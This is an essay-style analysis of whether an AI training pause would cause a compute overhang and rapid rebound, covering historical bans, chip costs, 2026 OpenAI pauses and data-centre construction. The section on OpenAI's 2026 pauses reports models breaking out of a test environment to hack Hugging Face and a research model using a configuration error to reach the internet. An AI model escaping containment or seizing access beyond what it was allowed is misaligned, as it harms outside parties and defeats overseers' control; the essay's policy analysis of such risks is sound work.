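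The graph for optical cables looks more like an overhang, but the technology itself caused the pause. The fourth generation of cables required three changes at once, so it arrived late and was a large improvement. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Factories improved greatly in those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. He found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that costs hadn't fallen sharply.

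He offers three explanations for the lack of examples:

1. **Bans outlast their terms.** The coalition that passed a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become weaker. Governments also tend to replace bans with other restrictions. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1975. The rules have loosened since, but they are still stricter than before the halt.
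2. **Money and talent leave.** Investors move to other fields when a ban makes a technology look less promising. Students choose other careers, and it takes longer to attract skilled people back than to attract capital.
3. **Demand for the input falls.** If AI firms buy fewer chips, manufacturers have less reason to improve them.

Heninger concludes that if a ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His search is some evidence for that, but his examples suggest that very few of the graphs include a long, externally imposed interruption that was then completely lifted. If there were only three such cases and each had a 50% chance of producing catch-up growth, there would be a one in eight chance that none of them did.

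His last example, nuclear power, is weaker still. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Advocates hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, whereas the old trend, if it had continued until today, would have made them a million times cheaper. But builders had probably reduced costs partly by building reactors, so they lost that source of improvement when they built fewer. AI chips have many uses besides large training runs, so a ban on those runs wouldn't stop the chips from improving in the same way.

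### Whether chips would keep getting cheaper

Readers of the August 2023 LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argued about whether a pause would build up an overhang. One pointed out that Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as fast at running AI models as the 3090. If Nvidia released three more such generations during a three-year pause, $1 billion would buy 64 times as much compute. The reader also assumed that methods would improve by another factor of 64 and that firms would double their spending each year. The first training run after the pause could then be, in effect, 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

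That is much too high. Nvidia released those two cards about two years apart, so three generations would take about six years. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years and methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier calculations on waiting, together they give a factor of 62 after three years. Doubling spending each year raises it to about 500. A 500-fold increase would still be very large, and no developer has ever made one in a single step.

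The post's author replied that manufacturers plan for the demand they expect. Chips were in short supply in 2023 even without a pause, which suggests that manufacturers were already cautious about expanding. They would be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly needed fewer chips. Others answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that customers would want more and more chips to run existing models.

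AI has become a much larger part of the chip market since 2023, so a fall in AI firms' orders would now hurt manufacturers more. But a ban on large training runs wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2026 demand for that service exceeded supply. One commenter thought we could realistically hope only for a pause on the largest runs, and that such a pause would produce about 90% of the overhang problem. This seems roughly right for a pause of two or three years. Over ten years, investors would probably lose interest in buying hardware for models that never improved much.

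### Time gained and time lost

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* mainly argues that a fast rebound needn't cancel the benefit of a pause. The rebound would do net harm only if it were so fast that researchers ended up with less useful time than they would have had without a pause. The author doubts this would happen, because progress also depends on research, engineering and staff, and a pause would reduce investment in all of them. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so firms couldn't do several years of it in a few months.

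An example shows how fast the rebound would have to be. Suppose the best AI is at level 6 on some scale, AGI is at level 10, progress is one level a year, and a three-year pause starts now. Safety researchers can learn something from today's models, but they learn more once models reach level 8.

| Case | AGI arrives after | Time before level 8 | Time between level 8 and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
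| Progress resumes at the old rate | 7 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Progress resumes at twice the old rate | 5 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Progress resumes at four times the old rate | 4 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| Immediate jump back to the old trend | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |

If progress resumes at its old rate, safety researchers gain time and lose none. If it resumes at twice that rate, they gain two years with weaker models but lose one with models close to AGI, so the pause helps them unless a year with the stronger models is worth more than two with the weaker ones. In the last two cases, the pause doesn't delay AGI, so it does harm if a year close to AGI is worth even slightly more than an earlier one.

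The length of the pause matters too. If AGI would have arrived in four years without a pause, a five-year pause makes that illegal. Even if capabilities jump back to the trend as soon as the pause ends, researchers have five years before AGI instead of four, though they have no models above level 8 to work with during that time.

Past experience suggests a rebound somewhere between these cases. Firms took more than three years to exceed GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 100, but OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training tenfold within months. After a pause, firms would already own the chips, believe in large runs and fear coming second, but each of the largest runs would still take several months. Compute could therefore quite plausibly grow at twice the old rate for a year or two, but it seems unlikely to return immediately to the trend after a long pause.

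### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

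OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

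These pauses were far too short to test Stein-Perlman's models. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows by about 5% in 11 days and about 12% in the 25 days of both pauses together. In the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, 12% more compute removes about half a percent of the removable error. Nobody could reliably distinguish a rebound of that size from the ordinary differences between models. OpenAI also continued much of its other research during the pauses.

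The September pause did end in the way Heninger describes bans ending. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If that ratio held for an entire training run, the extra compute would equal about six weeks of growth at the fivefold rate, which is longer than the two pauses combined.

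OpenAI wants such conditions to become normal. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. By mid-November the company was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow releases. Such a rule lets runs continue one at a time as developers meet the conditions, so it is less likely than a ban with an expiry date to cause a sudden jump across the industry.

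### Data centres kept going up

Builders kept adding hardware during the pauses. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which uses satellite images, finds that US developers began building 8.4 GW of data-centre capacity from July to September. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter, which was a record, but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they began building another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record.

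OpenAI's pauses probably had little to do with the dip. Developers decide on sites long before they start building, and a few very large buildings can shift the totals. A reader of Cleanview's analysis calculated that if construction of October's three largest buildings had started a month earlier, the quarterly fall would have been 14% instead of 28%.

Cleanview counts 58 GW under construction in the United States, compared with 65 GW already operating. If a long pause on training began now and developers finished everything they had started, US capacity would grow by almost 90% without any new projects. Some developers would surely cancel projects, and not all of the capacity is for AI. But so much is already under way that falling demand for the input, Heninger's third explanation, would take a few years to have much effect.

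Construction may slow for other reasons. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) cites a count of at least 47 large US projects blocked by authorities, delayed or withdrawn during the year. It also cites Bernstein analysts who consider only about 35% of the planned projects credible. In November a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion of share value. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the crash to doubts about revenue rather than to Democratic victories in the midterm elections. They cite a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

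The elections may matter more for later construction. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres, and according to Cleanview those states hold 41% of planned US capacity. A pause on construction is almost the opposite of a pause on training, because if firms keep enlarging their training runs while construction slows, they use up spare hardware instead of accumulating it.

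### Limits on chips as well as training

Stein-Perlman points out that the overhang argument doesn't apply to every way of slowing AI. For instance, a policy that makes compute more expensive leaves firms with fewer chips to use later. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* would go further and pause the construction of advanced chip factories. The commenter argues that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as quickly as they could with software. Factory lead times support this, since even a very rich firm would wait years for the missing chips.

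Better methods could still build up an overhang while the number of chips stayed the same. The table shows what the $50 billion recipe would cost after a five-year pause if, where the policy allows, hardware gets cheaper and methods improve at the rates assumed above.

| What the pause stops | What continues to improve | Cost of the recipe after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | Chips and methods | $51 million |
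| Large runs and research on methods | Chips | $12.5 billion |
| Large runs and chip production | Methods | $206 million |
| All of these | Nothing | $50 billion |

The figures of $51 million and $206 million are probably too low. Many improvements in methods work best at large scale, and researchers might not find or need them if runs stopped growing. A shortage of compute could also push researchers towards efficient methods they had neglected. Stein-Perlman doubts this, because he thinks laboratories are already trying to improve their algorithms and can't easily move staff from one kind of work to the other.

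On these assumptions, pausing chip production and large training runs would keep hardware from accumulating, but the amount of hardware needed to build AGI would still fall unless the pause also covered research. A pause on research would be very hard to enforce, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

A gradually rising ceiling is a more modest option. *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly suggests that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models. Suppose the compute used in the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year. After three years under a fixed ceiling, it would be 1/125 of what it would have been. If the ceiling tripled each year, the gap would be only a factor of 4.6. Firms would then have much less room for a sudden jump when the ceiling was lifted, and they would have gained experience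 with larger runs.

All of these limits would work only if AGI needs a large training run. If Byrnes is right that about ten chips are enough, a ceiling on large runs would never affect the run that produces AGI.
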